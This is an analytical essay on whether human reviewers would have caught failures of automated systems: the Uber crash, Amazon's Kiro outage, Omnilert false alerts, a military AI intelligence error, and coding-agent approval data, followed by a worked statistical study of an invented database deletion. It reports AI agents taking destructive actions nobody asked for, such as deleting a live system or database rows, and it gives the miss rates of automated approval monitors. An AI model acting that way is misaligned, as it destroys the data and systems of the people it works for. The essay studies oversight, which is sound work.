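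The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. According to its report, Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, a safeguard that did not depend on the operator. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that this braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it left the emergency braking on and put a second operator in each car.

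### Amazon and "manual action"

In February 2026 the Financial Times linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to a December 2025 outage at the company's cloud division, AWS. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes Kiro had made by itself.

Amazon replied in a post that GeekWire identifies as "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". The post attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It describes the cause as "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool", with or without AI, or through "manual action". Amazon says the interruption affected only one service in one region and that no customers inquired about it.

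Amazon's claim is about what could happen, and a person with the same permissions could certainly have deleted the same system. But Amazon gives no evidence in its post on whether an engineer trying to fix the same problem would have done so. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but the reported statement included no error rates. Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error but did not. That is a fair description of the event, but one outage cannot show that engineers make such errors less often than AI tools do.

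The accounts also leave open whether anyone reviewed the change. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action. But a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to The Stack. A human reviewer let this failure through if an engineer saw the plan to delete the system and approved it, but if nobody saw the plan, there was no human verdict to compare with the AI's.

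Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on a second engineer catching at least some harmful changes. Amazon could test this by planting a few in the new reviews.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system called Omnilert sent a false alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been eating Doritos. Several people judged the alert before anyone knew it was false. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline.

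| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, four students allege that officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed them. By then, three people had recognised the false alarm and judged it correctly within two minutes. Their judgement did not stop the police response, so they completed only two of the three steps in a catch.

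The Baltimore Banner, citing a report by the state's inspector general for education, explains why the principal initially missed the cancellation. She opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, although the district says it sends alerts to most staff only for their awareness. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the Omnilert app so that they all see the same information.

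Omnilert's own monitoring staff reviewed the same image and forwarded it to the school district, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The district's safety officials cancelled the false alarm. Whether a human would have caught the error therefore depends on which reviewer is meant.

The cancellation is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police. An official who cancelled every forwarded alert without looking would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. To find out whether the officials can recognise a gun, the district would have to plant some images of real guns among the alerts.

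Investigators have even less evidence when the software misses a gun. A student injured in a 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its gun-detection system was running but failed to identify the gunman's weapon. Staff review the system's alerts, so if it raised none, there may be no human judgment of that footage. Investigators could still mix the footage with recordings of ordinary school days and show it to security staff who don't recognise the incident, to see whether they spot the gun.

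### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to act on it. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. The CNN story relies on four anonymous sources, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

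Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the public account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. Military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. Keating nonetheless calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but it assumes that the AI made the mistake and that the analyst would have done better without it, and neither is established.

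Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said the problem exists "with or without AI", but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Her experience supports the view that an analyst without AI could make this kind of mistake, but we can't tell from it how often one would have done so with the same material.

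Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop often have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not report it. His decision proves that a human can catch such an error, but it is not enough to estimate how likely a human is to do so, because nobody knows how many of his colleagues would have reported the launch.

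### Which claims anyone tested

| Case | Claim about people | Evidence for it | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | An attentive operator would likely have had time to respond | Sight lines, braking tests and sensor timings | Recordings of other operators on the same stretch of road |
| Amazon | The same issue could occur through manual action | None published | Engineers with the same permissions try to fix the same fault in a copy of the system |
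| Baltimore County | Safety staff recognised the false alarm | A timestamped cancellation, made before the outcome | Planted images of real guns among the usual false alarms |
| Chinese ship | Such failures exist with or without AI | A former officer's experience | Analysts assess the same raw material, half of them with the AI tool |

Amazon's statement and Schneider's remark come closest to claiming that a human would have done the same, but nobody has published a test of either. The NTSB did test its claim about the operator, at least physically, and found that a human would not have done the same.

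### What coding-agent makers publish

An investigator of the invented case can compare the engineer with other users. Anthropic published a 97% approval rate in August 2026, up from 93% in its March figures, and does not explain the difference. The automatic approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it refuses far less often than users do.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the approver missed about 9. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The approver also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, but these may be easier or harder to spot than cases where an agent exceeds its authority in good faith.

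Anthropic also compared manual and automatic review in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic approver.

People let these failures through at work, which makes them more realistic than the failures in the experiment with paid testers. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates. And they cannot show how many failures a person would have caught among those the approver missed.

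### The lost invoices, investigated

The company in the invented case could now proceed as follows.

1. It freezes the record before anyone writes a timeline. It copies the session log, the approver's inputs and verdicts, the software versions and settings, and whatever remains of the database's details, such as its size and the date of the last change.
2. It fixes the reviewer. She is an engineer who has approved agent commands by hand for at least a year and still does. She sees each command with the terminal output and spends about four seconds on it.
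3. It mixes the session with 19 harmless ones that contain similar deletions, following the rules for blind review.
4. It recruits 20 such engineers who have not heard about the loss, and records their verdicts on every command.

Suppose 13 of the 20 refuse the deletion. If a refusal would have saved the invoices, the estimated catch probability is 65%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 82%. The interval includes one half, so the result does not establish that most comparable engineers would have refused. But an investigator who began with no view either way would now be about 90% confident that the true share is above one half. If the share stayed at 65%, the company would need about 43 reviewers in total for the interval to exclude one half.

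The reading changes if the reviewers also refused many harmless deletions. The correction for guessing does not suit reviewers who are merely more suspicious in a study than at work. For them, the company can use the signal detection model to estimate what they would have caught at the engineer's usual threshold for refusing:

expected catch rate = Φ(*z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*) + *z*(*w*))

*c* is the share of reviewers who refused the fatal deletion, *f* is the share of harmless deletions they refused, and *w* is the share of harmless deletions the engineer refused at work. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and Φ converts a position back into a share. Suppose someone checks what the deletions she refused would have removed, then calculates from her records that *w* is 5%.

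| Harmless deletions refused in the study | 65%, corrected for guessing | 65%, adjusted to the engineer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 65% |
| 10% | 61% | 51% |
| 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 30% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |

At 20%, the two methods give estimates on opposite sides of one half. Neither model is exactly right, so the company should not rely on a correction this large. It would do better to repeat the review with instructions that bring the reviewers' refusals closer to the usual rate. If engineers at this company refused a fifth of harmless deletions in their normal work, the company would not need to adjust the estimate. Their caution would have protected the invoices but caused many interruptions.

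The last step is whether a refusal would have worked. In the earlier example, the invoices survived 15 of 20 replays that included one. Multiplying 65% by 75% gives about 49%, with an interval of roughly 30% to 70%. If the reviewers refused 5% of the harmless deletions, the finding could read like this:

Twenty engineers who approve agent commands by hand, and who did not know about the loss, reviewed the session at working speed, mixed in with 19 harmless ones. They saw the commands and the terminal output. Thirteen refused the deletion (65%, 95% interval 43% to 82%). They refused 5% of the harmless deletions, the same share as the company's own engineer did last year. The invoices survived in 15 of 20 replays that included a refusal, so human approval would have saved them about half the time (roughly 30% to 70%). It is therefore unclear whether a human reviewer would probably have prevented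 the loss. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and may have been more alert than usual. Because the study covered only one command, it does not show whether engineers or the approver make fewer mistakes overall. If the company returns approvals to engineers, it should still expect to lose data to some commands like this one. A rule that blocks the deletion of any database without a backup would have saved the invoices whoever was reviewing.
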